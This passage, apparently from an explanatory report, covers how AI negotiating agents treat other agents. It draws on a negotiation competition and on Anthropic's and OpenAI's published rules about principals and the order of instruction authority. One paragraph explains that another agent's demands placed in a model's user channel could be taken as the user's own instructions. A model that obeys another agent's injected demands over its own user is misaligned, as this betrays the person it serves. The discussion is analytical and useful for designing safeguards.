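The researchers found no interaction between warmth and dominance, so the evidence does not show that the two strengthen each other, but it does suggest that an agent can have both. *Therapist 2.0* also shows that warmth in this competition, which is a way of dealing with others, differs from unconditional cooperation, because an agent can be polite and sympathetic while conceding very little.

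A trainer can draw only limited conclusions from the competition. The overall ranking counted how counterparts felt about the negotiation, which favours warm agents by design, although warm agents also earned more points in negotiations with several issues to trade. Participants chose their own prompts, so the warm ones may have been better in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also studied only single encounters, in which nobody could retaliate later. Walking away was enough to make ruthlessness unprofitable because a negotiator sees a bad offer before accepting it, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma learns of a defection only after suffering it.

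### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two large developers have published rules that bear on how their models should treat other agents. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models, distinguishes Claude's "principals" from everyone else. Claude acts on behalf of its principals and gives weight to their instructions. An agent that negotiates for another person is not a principal, even if it is another copy of Claude.

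Anthropic wants Claude to be courteous to such agents "if they maintain basic courtesy too". Claude does not have to follow their instructions, and it may treat them with suspicion if they turn out to be adversarial. Claude should be honest and considerate towards a person on the other side of a negotiation, but "without representing their interests".

Of the targets here, this is closest to good faith at first with verification. As with a reciprocator, courtesy and trust depend on how the other agent behaves, but the response to bad conduct is suspicion, and the passage doesn't mention retaliation. The rule about representing interests also sets the limit that an agent spending its user's money needs. Anthropic does not ask for unconditional compliance even between copies of Claude working for one owner. A copy that directs others should treat what they send back as information, not instructions.

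OpenAI starts from the person the model serves. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. None of the five values mentions other agents, so a model's conduct towards them has to follow mainly from what its user wants and from minimising harm. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that models should also follow relevant social norms under the revision, which might include fair dealing.

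The Spec's order of authority determines whether another agent can give the model instructions. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges that this order "remains fundamentally unchanged" from the previous version. In an older text, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), tool messages and quoted text have no authority by default, so a demand from B that reached A this way would only be information. But the same text describes the user's channel as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", and if A's developer put B's messages there as plain text, A might treat B's demands as instructions from its own user.

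OpenAI's approach therefore fits neither target exactly. It leaves the choice between generosity and retaliation largely to the user, within limits that OpenAI and the developer set. The revision may widen that choice, because it makes controlling side effects a user-level principle, and thezvi notes that users can explicitly override such principles. If A retaliated in a ten-firm pool, the resulting shortages for honest members would be one such side effect.

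Neither company's rules specify how large a response to a defection should be, how long it should last, or how much of a user's money an agent may give up to keep a partner. A firm that uses either company's model to manage its orders has to set those limits in its own instructions.
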